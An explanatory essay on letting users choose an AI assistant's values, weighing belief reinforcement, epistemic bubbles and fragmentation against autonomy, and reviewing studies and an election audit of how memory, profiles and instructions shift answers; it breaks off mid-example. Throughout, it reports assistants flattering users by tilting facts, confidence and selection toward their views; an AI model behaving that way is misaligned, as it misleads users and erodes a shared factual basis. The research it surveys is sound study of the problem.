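# Personalized AI Values and the Risk of Belief Reinforcement and Epistemic Fragmentation

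## The proposal to let users choose an AI's values, and the objection to it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can answer a moral or political question from more than one standpoint, and one proposal is to let the user choose which. Suppose one neighbour wants less immigration and another wants more. Each tells an assistant to adopt their outlook, then asks whether the country should admit more immigrants next year. The first neighbour reads about pressure on housing and public services, and the second reads about labour shortages and economic growth. Every sentence in both answers may be accurate, but each neighbour has gained more reasons for a view they already held and has not seen the reasons given to the other.

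Supporters of user choice see nothing wrong here, since each of the two adults got the perspective they asked for. Critics expect such assistants to confirm what people already believe, harden their views and eventually divide the public. The number of people this could affect is uncertain. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters asked.

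The dispute is about contested questions, which are moral or political questions on which informed and reasonable people disagree. An example is how many immigrants a country should admit, as opposed to the factual question of how many arrived last year. Defenders of personalization do not generally want the facts to vary with the user. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, holds that factual accuracy must stay the same for everyone, leaves style and tone to the individual, and puts value-laden topics in a middle category where personalization needs safeguards. The neighbours' case shows why that middle category is awkward, since two answers can both be accurate and still select entirely different material.

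### Where the proposal came from

In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, users were complaining that its answers were politically biased. OpenAI, its developer, already told the human reviewers who rated the model's outputs not to favour any political group. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) promised better default behaviour and, under the heading "Define your AI's values, within broad bounds", proposed letting users customize the assistant within limits set by society. OpenAI accepted that this meant allowing outputs that other people, including the company itself, might strongly disagree with.

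OpenAI justified letting users choose an AI's values by arguing that if it set all the limits alone, or built a single monolithic system for everybody, it would break its Charter's commitment to "avoid undue concentration of power". In the same passage, it acknowledged the objection that customization taken to the extreme would risk "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". OpenAI did not say where the extreme begins, and proposed to seek public input on the limits. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by the company's chief executive, also raises the concern about who will hold power, while OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes ChatGPT as objective by default.

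Academic researchers proposed user choice for a different reason. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) criticizes what it calls the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Developers tune their models on ratings from small pools of paid workers, typically fewer than 100 people and mostly in the United States. In one project, five contractors supplied half of the data. On this view, a supposedly general model is already personalized to people its users didn't choose, and letting each user supply the feedback would at least make the tailoring open.

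Kirk and colleagues then listed the possible benefits and risks of such tailoring for individuals and society. The individual benefits include autonomy, and the individual risks include the reinforcement of bias, which they trace to two mechanisms, selection and confirmation. In selection, people rate only the answers they see, the system learns from those ratings, and later answers increasingly resemble earlier ones. In confirmation, a model repeats the assumptions in a user's question. They list polarization as a societal risk and describe it as a negative externality of the individual risk, meaning a harm that private use imposes on everyone else.

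Support for that last step came largely from analogy with social media feeds, search engines and recommender systems. Personalized assistants had not yet reached the mass market, and Kirk and colleagues called much of their work informed speculation. The step also requires that people's biases differ, because reinforcing a bias that everyone holds would produce a shared error rather than division.

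Their remedy was three tiers of limits. At the top, model providers block content that is very likely illegal, such as terrorist material, and nobody further down can lift the block. In the middle, the provider or the company that builds an application on the model adds its own restrictions and requirements. Their example of a requirement is that a model present several viewpoints on a contentious topic, such as whether cannabis should be legal. Users then choose freely within those limits. They left open which principles should decide what goes in which tier.

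*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), a revised version, appeared after ChatGPT had acquired a memory of past conversations. It now leaves the middle tier to each organization's discretion, so one developer might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only centrist positions. This is realistic, but it is in tension with OpenAI's original reason for user choice because it gives much of the decision back to the companies. Competition among developers reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

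### Setting a stance and having one inferred

Kirk and colleagues give a simple formal definition of personalization. A language model ordinarily produces text from the probability of the next word given the preceding words, *p*(next word | preceding words). In a personalized model, the probability also depends on the user, *p*(next word | preceding words, user). The formula does not specify how the model gets information about the user, which matters a great deal in this dispute.

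In stance setting, the user explicitly tells the assistant which values or position to adopt, as in the neighbours' case. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, a recent essay, favours a version in which the assistant lists ideological perspectives and the user must pick one before getting an answer. The essay concedes that the extra step is a nuisance but says it makes the bias visible.

In inferred personalization, an AI system adapts to a user's likely views, based on past conversations, stored memories or a profile, without the user asking it to. CITP Blog reports a test of this from the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections. Researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer without being shown the memory setting. In these preliminary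 results, memory moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The slant was in what the answers emphasized, and the judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

Vocabulary alone can have a similar effect. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in three countries, swapping politically loaded terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" while keeping the underlying question fixed. The swap reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. Loaded terms carry assumptions, so a model may be responding to the term rather than to a guess about the person. The neighbours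 could not tell which had happened, and they could receive opposed answers without either having set a stance.

Sycophancy is a separate matter. An assistant is sycophantic when it changes what it says, or how favourably it judges something, to match what the user believes or wants rather than the evidence. An assistant that gives the first neighbour the best case for lower immigration on request is following an instruction, but it would be sycophantic if it praised a badly designed study because the neighbour welcomed the conclusion.

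### Bubbles, echo chambers and a divided public

The fear that personalization will divide people is older than chatbots. From 2001, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the internet would let people limit their information to views they already liked, and that like-minded groups that hear no dissent tend to become more extreme. Eli Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) shifted attention from people's choices to the software that tailored their search results and news feeds in ways few of them knew about. Later research suggests that filter bubbles polarize people less than these writers feared. But those systems only selected from texts that other people had written, whereas an AI assistant can adapt the argument itself because it writes the text.

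Much of this discussion conflated two ideas that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen separated in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). In an epistemic bubble, opposing views are missing because they never reach the person. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, people who get their news from friends, and who chose those friends for their company, will miss a good deal. In an echo chamber, people may well hear opposing views, but the sources have been discredited in advance, so hearing them changes little. An assistant that leaves out the case for more immigration helps to build a bubble. If it also says that everyone who makes that case is paid by employers, it begins to build an echo chamber.

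Some writing about AI uses "echo chamber" more loosely than Nguyen does. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) fed opinionated statements to five chatbots and found that all of them tended to agree, some more than others. This agreement is closer to sycophancy. It is not an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense because it does not involve attacking anyone's credibility.

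"Polarization" also has two meanings. Ideological polarization is growing distance between groups' positions on issues. Affective polarization is growing dislike and distrust between political groups, however far apart they are on the issues. The neighbours might drift further apart on immigration and still lend each other tools, or they might come to despise each other without either changing their mind about any policy.

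Epistemic fragmentation is a less familiar harm. *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for online advertising. All readers of a printed newspaper see the same advertisements, so a teacher who spots one that exploits teenagers' worries about their bodies can complain on their behalf. If the same advertisement is targeted at teenagers online, the teacher never sees it and cannot complain. Applied to assistants, epistemic fragmentation is the loss of a shared stock of facts, arguments and sources, because each person receives a different account that others cannot see or challenge. The paper points out that fragmentation can happen without a filter bubble, because a person may see varied material and still not know what others see.

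Refusing to personalize carries the risk of homogenization, in which one widely used assistant pushes everyone toward the same views and errors. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models was followed by a rise of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Whether that is harmful depends on one's view of neutrality, but it means a uniform assistant can't be treated as a harmless baseline for judging a personalized one.

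### The objection as a chain of claims

Put together, the objection to letting users choose an assistant's values makes seven claims:

1. An assistant that receives a stance from its user, or infers one, adopts it.
2. Its answers on contested questions then become one-sided.
3. One-sided answers produce belief reinforcement, a rise in the strength or extremity of a belief the user already held.
4. Large numbers of people choose assistants of this kind and keep using them.
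5. The private effects add up to public harm.
6. That harm outweighs the loss of freedom involved in preventing it.
7. Guaranteed exposure to opposing views would help.

Any of these claims can be false even if the others are true. An assistant could adopt a user's values and still give a balanced answer; Kirk and colleagues observe that a person may want both their own culture as the reference point and a fair account of the alternatives. One-sided answers may also fail to change anyone's beliefs. Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses which peers to trust because they believe in it too. Their agreement should count for very little, because they were chosen for it. A user who remembers telling the assistant what to think could discount its agreement for the same reason. Whether people do so is an empirical question, and an assistant that infers their views without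 telling them gives them no cue to try.

Many users may not want an assistant that only agrees with them. But division may arise even if no one sets an AI's stance. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes how models that began identical could diverge if users with different politics pick different models and each model is refined on its own users' feedback.

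The first five claims are empirical, and a series of claims that must all be true is less likely to hold than it appears. If, for illustration, each of the five had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. This weakens the objection less than it might seem to, because some versions of it do not need all five claims. Epistemic fragmentation does not depend on belief reinforcement, since two neighbours whose convictions have not changed may still no longer share any facts to argue from. And a person who is more confident than the evidence warrants may be worse off whether or not the public is divided.

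Experiments cannot settle how to weigh harm against freedom. Anyone who restricts users' choices to protect those users' own beliefs has to answer a charge of epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with a person's inquiry without consent in order to improve what that person believes. Restricting choice to protect other people from the effects of a divided public has a different justification, which depends on the fifth claim being true.

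The last claim concerns a remedy, so a person could accept the six before it and still reject it. One design is an exposure floor, a minimum of opposing argument or evidence that the assistant gives on contested questions and that the user cannot switch off. The other is an overridable default, which applies unless the user explicitly asks for something else. The rule about several viewpoints that Kirk and colleagues mentioned in 2023 would work as a floor if a company imposed it in the middle tier, where users could not change it. Nguyen's distinction between epistemic bubbles and echo chambers suggests that a floor would affect people differently. Someone in an epistemic bubble has not heard the opposing arguments, and hearing them can be enough to end the bubble. Someone in an echo chamber has already learned to distrust whoever makes those arguments, and may take hearing them as confirmation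 of existing beliefs.

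## How an assistant comes to share a user's stance

The objection begins with the claims that an assistant adopts a user's stance when it receives or infers it, and that its answers on contested questions then become one-sided. Whether this happens depends partly on how information about the user reaches the model. A developer can put that information in the model's context, which is all the text the model processes before it writes an answer, or in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Custom instructions, stored memories and user profiles go into the context, while tuning a model on a user's ratings changes its parameters.

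### A written instruction

The first neighbour could type "answer from the standpoint of someone who wants less immigration" at the start of a chat. They could also save the sentence in ChatGPT's custom instructions, which the software adds to every new conversation. The model stays the same, but it now predicts each word from text that includes the instruction, so words that fit the requested standpoint become more probable. The neighbour can read, reword or delete the instruction.

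Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, ran a small test of custom instructions on GPT-4o. They wrote four short statements for each of two invented users, on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. One set matched typical Republican views and the other typical Democratic views, but neither named a party. They entered the statements as custom instructions and asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers to the "Republican" referred more to the economy and local matters, while those to the "Democrat" referred more to democracy and global matters. The answers to the "Democrat" were also the closest to those from an account with no stated views, which fits earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left by default.

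Eight questions and a qualitative reading can't establish how large the effect is. The design also doesn't quite meet the earlier definition of stance setting, because the statements went into a box that asked what else ChatGPT should know about the user. Someone who writes there that abortion should be illegal has shared a view but hasn't asked for conservative answers about the economy, yet ChatGPT's answers on the economy shifted too. So some of the adaptation may be inference even when users write every word themselves, and the neighbour who mentions immigration might get a different account of taxes.

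### Profiles and stored memories

A memory feature produces the same kind of text as a custom instruction, but software writes it instead of the user. The system extracts details from the user's conversations, stores them as short notes or a summary, and adds the relevant ones to the context when the user asks something new. As with custom instructions, the model's parameters don't change.

Users seldom tell an assistant what to remember about them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT memories and found that a direct command from the user had triggered only 4.64% of them, while the system made the rest automatically. OpenAI told users on its help page at the time that they were in control of what ChatGPT remembered, but this mainly meant that they could inspect and delete saved memories afterwards. These memories can be intimate, and *The Algorithmic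 Self-Portrait* (2026) gives the example of an entry recording that a user fears failure, especially in major career decisions.

It is hard to predict which views an assistant will save to memory. In a second version of their test, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tried to get ChatGPT to save the same political statements, but repeating them up to ten times did not work. They then discussed abortion with ChatGPT at length, and on the eighth message it saved a paragraph describing the user as a strong supporter of abortion rights, with reasons. Straight afterwards, they entered a bare statement of support for diversity programmes in a new chat, and ChatGPT saved it at once. For the Republican persona, it saved nothing from 11 messages in favour of gun rights. Once saved, the views affected answers in much the same way as the custom instructions had.

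### How much a profile changes the answers

To study chatbot memory with real users, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 students at US colleges for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, the students used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user was at fault.

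Each model answered with no information about the user, with a student's full conversations in context, or with a memory profile condensed from them. The table shows the rate of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | Without context | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
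| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three of the five models, a short profile raised agreement far more than the long conversations it summarized. One likely reason is that only the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Length alone also had some effect. Filling the context with unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student raised agreement by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

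A second test covered politics instead of personal disputes. The researchers asked two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including immigration and abortion. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own views. Having a student's conversations in the context made no significant difference on average. It mattered only if the model could infer the student's politics from them, and conversations about only recipes and spreadsheets would reveal little. To check what the model had inferred, the researchers had it describe the student's politics and asked the student whether the description was right. Claude Sonnet 4's description was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%. When the model understood a student's politics very accurately,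 its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it had no understanding of them.

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the user's preferences directly, so the models did not have to infer them. Their test, PRISK, contains 3,000 cases and compares four conditions: no personal information, a profile, a few retrieved memories, or both. The profile lists ten attributes such as age, profession, health and preferences. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100, with higher scores for less drift toward the user's preferences. The average score across the 13 models tested was about 87 with no personal information, 67 with memories, 31 with a profile and 25 with both.

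The answers depended on the profile's content. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in it, 94.8% of the answers flipped. Newer models were not reliably more resistant, since GPT-5.4 fell from 76 to 10 when it received a profile.

PRISK also measured how many useful options models leave out when they personalize advice. It combined 50 personas with 100 open-ended requests and listed the options that would be useful to each persona for each request. The models' answers covered about 81% of these options without personal information, but about 40% when the models had a profile and memories. The questions were not political, but the result shows how personalization could create an epistemic bubble by omission, without any false statements. Telling the models to consider first whether they needed the personal information helped little. In GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, coverage rose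 from 39% to 45%, compared with 87% without personal information.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), reports a much smaller effect. They gave 14 models messages from synthetic users and counted only inappropriate agreement, in which the model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. The effect of the user's own profile fell to 3.87 points when a long conversation about maths and science came between the profile and the message.

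The gap between PRISK's 62-point drop and Meta's 7-point rise comes largely from what each team counted. Wang and colleagues penalize any drift toward the user's preference, including drift the user would welcome, while the Meta team counts only agreement that the facts or circumstances did not justify. PRISK's broader measure is more relevant to the claim that assistants adopt a user's stance, because an assistant can adopt a stance without endorsing anything false, but it is less useful as a measure of harm.

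Both tests are also deliberately severe. The profiles are complete, correct and relevant to the question, whereas a real assistant's memory of a user may contain only a few stray notes, such as ones about a holiday and a job application.

### Advisers and debating partners

Personal information does not always make a model more compliant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) separates the emotional side of an answer, such as warmth and validation, from its substance, such as whether the model accepts the user's beliefs. The study tested nine models with and without a persona built from random demographic and personality traits. A judge model compared the two answers in each pair, so a result of 50% would mean the persona made no difference.

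Personalized answers to 250 requests for personal advice were warmer than unpersonalized ones, but they were more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 26.8% of pairs. Personalization usually made the models more willing to question how the user saw things. By contrast, in debates where the model first argued for a position and the user then disagreed, the personalized answer was more open to the user's view in 72.6% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl attribute this difference to the model's role, arguing that an adviser can use personal details to diagnose a problem, while a social peer uses them to avoid conflict.

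This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The researchers applied the labels "adviser" and "peer" to different sets of questions, and the judge looked for different things in each set, so the task may account for some of the contrast. The personas also contained no political opinions, so greater openness in a debate shows that a model holds its own position less firmly, not that it is moving toward a stance it has inferred.

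Kelley and Riedl also tested longer debates, in which one model, Qwen3 235B, defended a position against ten rounds of objections from a second AI. Giving the model its opponent's persona did not make it abandon its position significantly more often, but it did give way more often when the opponent included personal experience in the objections. How a user argues may therefore matter more than what the system has stored about them.

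The advice results are also hard to reconcile with those from MIT and Penn State. Both teams used Reddit disputes in which the user was in the wrong, but Kelley and Riedl found no consistent change in how models assigned blame, while three of the five models in the earlier study became much more agreeable when they received a memory profile. The most likely explanation is again the instruction, since Kelley and Riedl supplied a persona and left the model to decide how to use it. If so, developers have considerable control over the effect, because they write the instruction that accompanies the profile.

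### ChatGPT in the last days before the midterms

The Princeton audit described earlier tested the combined effect in a commercial product, using what ChatGPT had stored about 160 of its users. They lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, a browser extension sent questions through their accounts and recorded the replies. Political scientists chose the questions, which covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. One question was how tariffs had affected the country. Another was whom to support in the Texas Senate race, with the cost of living given as the user's main concern.

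ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so a difference between an answer with memory and one without could be chance. The researchers therefore asked each question twice with memory and twice without, so they could compare the effect of memory with the ordinary variation between two answers without it. Two AI judges, one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). CITP Blog reports that the difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without memory.

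That figure shows that memory changed the slant, but not in which direction. A second comparison found the shift of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own side. The researchers had asked participants about their politics but never gave ChatGPT the answers, so any tailoring had to come from information it already had.

This shift is very small. If the scores follow a bell curve, an answer with memory would favour the user's side more than an answer without it about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if memory had no effect. Hardly anyone could detect that in a single answer. The slant seems to lie in emphasis. An answer about tariffs might begin with factory jobs for one user and grocery prices for another, and both could be accurate.

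The average could reflect a slight tilt for everyone, or a stronger tilt for the few users whose past conversations reveal their politics. The MIT and Penn State results would predict the second pattern. Even with memory off, the model can often still see the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. The audit therefore measures only the effect of memory, and the total effect of personalization could be larger.

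The results are also preliminary, and some have already changed. The journalism site Nieman Lab quoted a 9 November version of the analysis in which answers with memory cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter. The 18 November version reports no substantial differences in sources or tone.

### Tuning on one user's ratings

The remaining route changes the model by training. Developers commonly tune a model on human ratings, using a reward that scores how good an answer is for a given question: *r*(question, answer). The ratings come from many people, so the reward reflects a blend of their tastes. To personalize the model, a developer makes the reward depend on the user as well:

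*r*(question, answer, user)

The same answer can now earn a high reward for one neighbour and a low one for the other. Training uses pairs of answers in which the user preferred A to B. The predicted probability of that preference is

*P*(user prefers A to B) = σ(*r*(question, A, user) − *r*(question, B, user)),

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the preferences that people actually expressed as probable as possible.

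The method that Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested does not need a separate program to calculate the reward. It defines the reward by how much more likely the tuned model is to give that answer to that user than the original model was to give it to anyone:

*r*(question, answer, user) = β log [*p*<sub>tuned</sub>(answer | question, user) / *p*<sub>original</sub>(answer | question)]

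The constant β controls how far the tuned model may move from the original. A learned code represents each user and takes the place of ten words at the start of the question. This code mixes components that all users share, in proportions learned for each person. A second part of the training objective uses a generic user code so that the model also works for people who have given it no ratings.

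This route is the least transparent. The neighbours would know they had rated some answers, but their codes would be strings of numbers, with no sentences to read or correct. If a code came to reflect a view on immigration, they could not find and delete that view.

The ratings came from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 models in 2023. Two years later, 530 of them returned to test whether the result suited them. Each person talked with four unlabelled models, nearly all of them versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. One was the original, one was tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, one had the same tuning but also used the person's individual code, and one was given a written description of the person in its context. The conversations covered a subject of the person's choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.

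When participants chose the best opening answer, they picked the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the model tuned on pooled ratings 28.5%, the original model 22.0% and the model with a written description 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the individually tuned model 5.78 points above the original on a 100-point scale, but only 1.46 points above the pooled model. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning from a diverse group of people, and adapting to the individual added little. The model with a written description did worst largely because its answers were shorter, and people tended to prefer longer ones.

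This result is a problem for supporters of user choice, who hoped that individual feedback would free people from the tastes of a few paid raters, because a broader pool of raters seems to achieve most of that without personalization. It also gives critics little support, because a method that barely adapts to individuals is unlikely to entrench their opinions. Neither conclusion is firm, since *PRISM-X* measured which model people liked, not whether its political positions had moved toward theirs.

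Tuning made the models more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale applied by an AI judge. That figure pools both tuned models, so it reflects learning from ratings in general rather than the individual codes. The tuned models also became slightly less opinionated, by 0.11 points, the opposite of what one would expect if they were adopting their users' positions. Human ratings may favor agreement only fairly weakly to begin with. In three large collections of ratings, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred answer was more validating than the rejected one only slightly more often than it was less validating, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points.

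### Deliberate stance setting, and whether the facts move too

Participants in *PRISM-X* also rated how acceptable they found different ways of personalizing an assistant. Methods that rely on what users actively say or rate averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer things about users. Almost all the measurements above, however, concern memories, profiles or personas that the model received without any request to share the user's outlook, so they provide little direct evidence about users who set a stance on purpose.

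If reversing one preference in a profile reverses nearly all the answers, it is reasonable to infer that a plain instruction to adopt that preference would have at least as strong an effect. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research by Simmons in which models showed political bias after being assigned a liberal or conservative persona. But developers can train a model to treat profile information and instructions differently, for instance by having it depart from its default objectivity only when explicitly instructed to. Small effects from memory, like those in the Princeton audit, therefore can't be used to predict what happens when a user asks for partisanship.

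Most defenders of personalization want the facts to stay the same for everyone, so it matters whether a model that takes on a user's values also changes its factual claims. The evidence from inferred personalization is mixed. On a test of academic knowledge, Kelley and Riedl found that personas did not systematically make models more likely to yield to a user's wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found that profiles lowered accuracy on maths, common-sense and general-knowledge questions by up to 4.3%, but these questions had nothing to do with politics, so the errors seem to reflect distraction rather than partisanship.

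Assistants may be more likely to shift toward a user's view when the facts are politically charged. *AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok by having other language models play users with various ideologies. These simulated users revealed their ideology only indirectly, in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts, and recommended different news sources, depending on the user's apparent ideology. In 60% to 90% of conversations, they moved toward the user's initial view. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views, which may explain why it looks much larger than in the Princeton audit, where ordinary people sent a fixed set of questions.

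Differences in how confident an assistant sounds are easy to miss. It could give two neighbours the same figure for last year's immigration and the same studies of its effect on wages, but present the findings as settled to one and disputed to the other. Checking each statement for accuracy might not reveal the problem.

To test stance setting directly, researchers could instruct a model to argue from the left or the right, ask it factual questions whose answers are inconvenient for that side, and score both its answers and its confidence in them. Results from user profiles are a poor substitute because a model may treat an instruction as a role to perform without changing the facts, but treat a profile as evidence of what the user already believes.

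## Where respecting a user's values ends and sycophancy begins

The tests above measured how much assistants adapt to their users, but adaptation is not always a fault. If the first neighbour says they want less immigration and asks how immigration affects wages, a good answer may well differ from a good answer for the second neighbour. Whether an assistant can adopt a user's values without flattering the user's beliefs depends on which parts of the answer change.

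### Four parts of an answer

An answer to a contested question combines a tone, some value premises, some factual claims and a judgement of how good the arguments are.

Tone, which includes warmth, vocabulary and bluntness, can properly vary with the user. Kelley and Riedl's distinction between emotional and epistemic agreement suggests that an answer can be warm without being compliant. But softening the wording can also weaken the claim. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) imagine an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail but tells a hopeful boss that it "might not work out but there is still hope". The employee has moved toward the boss's view to please them, without endorsing it.

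Value premises concern what matters and how much, such as the view that a government should put the pay of its own low-paid workers ahead of the gains to newcomers. Tolety, Mika and colleagues, in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment*, ask whether agreeing with a harmless stance is sycophantic when no true answer exists. Such agreement need not be sycophantic, provided the assistant reasons from the premise and doesn't present it as proven. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly grade religious and value-based claims in a separate category instead of marking them true or false.

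*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, includes a category called "value-level sycophancy", in which a model takes the user's side in moral or social dilemmas whatever the circumstances. This is a fault, but it differs from adopting the user's values. A user who puts low-paid workers first can still favour a policy that harms those workers, and an assistant that applied the value consistently would point this out.

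Factual claims and judgements of an argument should not vary with the user. The neighbours' values can affect whether an argument is relevant to each of them, but not whether it is sound. A wage study of three towns with no comparison group is equally weak evidence for both neighbours.

### A test that changes only the user

For factual claims, there is a simple test. Keep the question fixed, change only the views the user has stated, and compare how probable the assistant makes the claim sound. An assistant passes if

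*P*(claim | question, user wants less immigration) = *P*(claim | question, user wants more immigration).

If the two probabilities differ, the difference is sycophantic, because a preference about immigration policy is not evidence about wages.

Botas and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea. They took 349 factual propositions, such as one about the effect of social media on teenagers' anxiety, and had language models write 32 prompts for each, with users who ranged from sceptical to convinced. Two AI judges read each prompt and each answer and estimated what the writer would consider a fair bet on the proposition. The researchers then fitted a line for each proposition:

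log-odds in the answer = *a* + *b* × log-odds in the prompt

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between a probability and one minus that probability. The slope *b* measures how much the answer changes when the user's apparent belief changes, and the Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100.

Among developers' main models in August 2026, scores ranged from 1 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7. Suppose a model with a score of 28 would put a claim at 50% for a neutral user. Its answer would imply about 40% to a user who sounded 20% sure, and about 60% to one who sounded 80% sure.

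Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task instead of asking a question, and the main models scored between 17 and 70 on tasks. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the user needed an accurate view, so a doctor's request for a report justifying a patient's discharge would qualify, but a request for school debate talking points would not. The increase matters for stance setting because that is also an instruction. However, the tasks contained doubtful factual assumptions, not requests to adopt an outlook, so they show a risk of stance setting without measuring it. The size of the scores also depends on the judge. One of the two judges scored every model 6 to 34 points higher on these tasks than the other did, although the ranking of models was stable.

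The test needs more care when the user's opinion is evidence. A doctor's opinion about a diagnosis, for example, should change an assistant's answer somewhat. Botas and colleagues therefore chose topics on which users were unlikely to know anything the model did not, and removed prompts that contained new evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) used a control instead. The researchers asked models for a probability with no opinion mentioned, then with an unnamed third party's opinion, and then with the same opinion in the user's own voice. If the estimate shifts more for the user's opinion than for the third party's, the model is responding to who holds the opinion. The models' estimates did shift more, including on moral judgements. The researchers could test those without an agreed right answer because they compared each model with itself.

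An assistant can pass the test and still be inaccurate. A model that gave both neighbours the same wrong figure would pass, and so would one too rigid to learn from good evidence.

### When every sentence is true

The test works well for a single claim because there is one probability to compare, but it is harder to apply to the choice of which claims to present. Suppose an assistant knows ten sound findings about immigration, five that one neighbour would welcome and five that the other would, and tells each neighbour only the five they would welcome. It would state any of the ten with the same confidence to either neighbour, so it passes the test on every claim, yet the neighbours come away with opposite pictures of immigration.

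Researchers can test the overall impression instead, and the Pander Score partly does this, since its judges read the whole answer before estimating its support for a proposition. But someone has to name the proposition beforehand, and a question such as whether to admit more immigrants involves dozens. Some variation in emphasis is also appropriate, because a person worried about low pay has good reason to want more detail about it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that selective framing makes neutrality hard to tell apart from soft endorsement, which makes agreement harder to detect automatically.

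A reasonable rule is that the user's values may decide which subjects an assistant covers, but not which results it reports. If the user cares about the pay of low-paid workers, the assistant should consider all the good evidence about it, including findings the user may not welcome. One way to check is to imagine a study's result reversed. An assistant that cites a study that shows wage losses should have been just as willing to cite it if it had shown gains. Someone must still judge which studies are good and how much space each deserves.

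A chatbot's choice of which facts to present may also entrench opinions more than its praise does. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes an experiment in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme, mainly by giving them one-sided facts.

### Three answers about wages

Suppose the first neighbour tells an assistant that they want less immigration, mainly to protect low-paid workers, and asks whether immigration lowers the wages of people born in the country. An answer that serves the neighbour's values with the full evidence might read:

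> Immigration probably doesn't lower wages by much on average. Estimates vary widely but cluster around zero, leaning slightly toward losses. The average estimate is that wages fall by about a quarter of one percent when immigrants' share of the workforce rises by one percentage point. Losses are more likely when the newcomers are low-skilled, and earlier immigrants seem to lose more than people born here. If you want to protect low-paid workers, this evidence is more relevant to which workers a country admits than to how many. A case for lower immigration overall would have to rest mainly on other grounds, such as housing, which need their own evidence.

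A selective answer might read:

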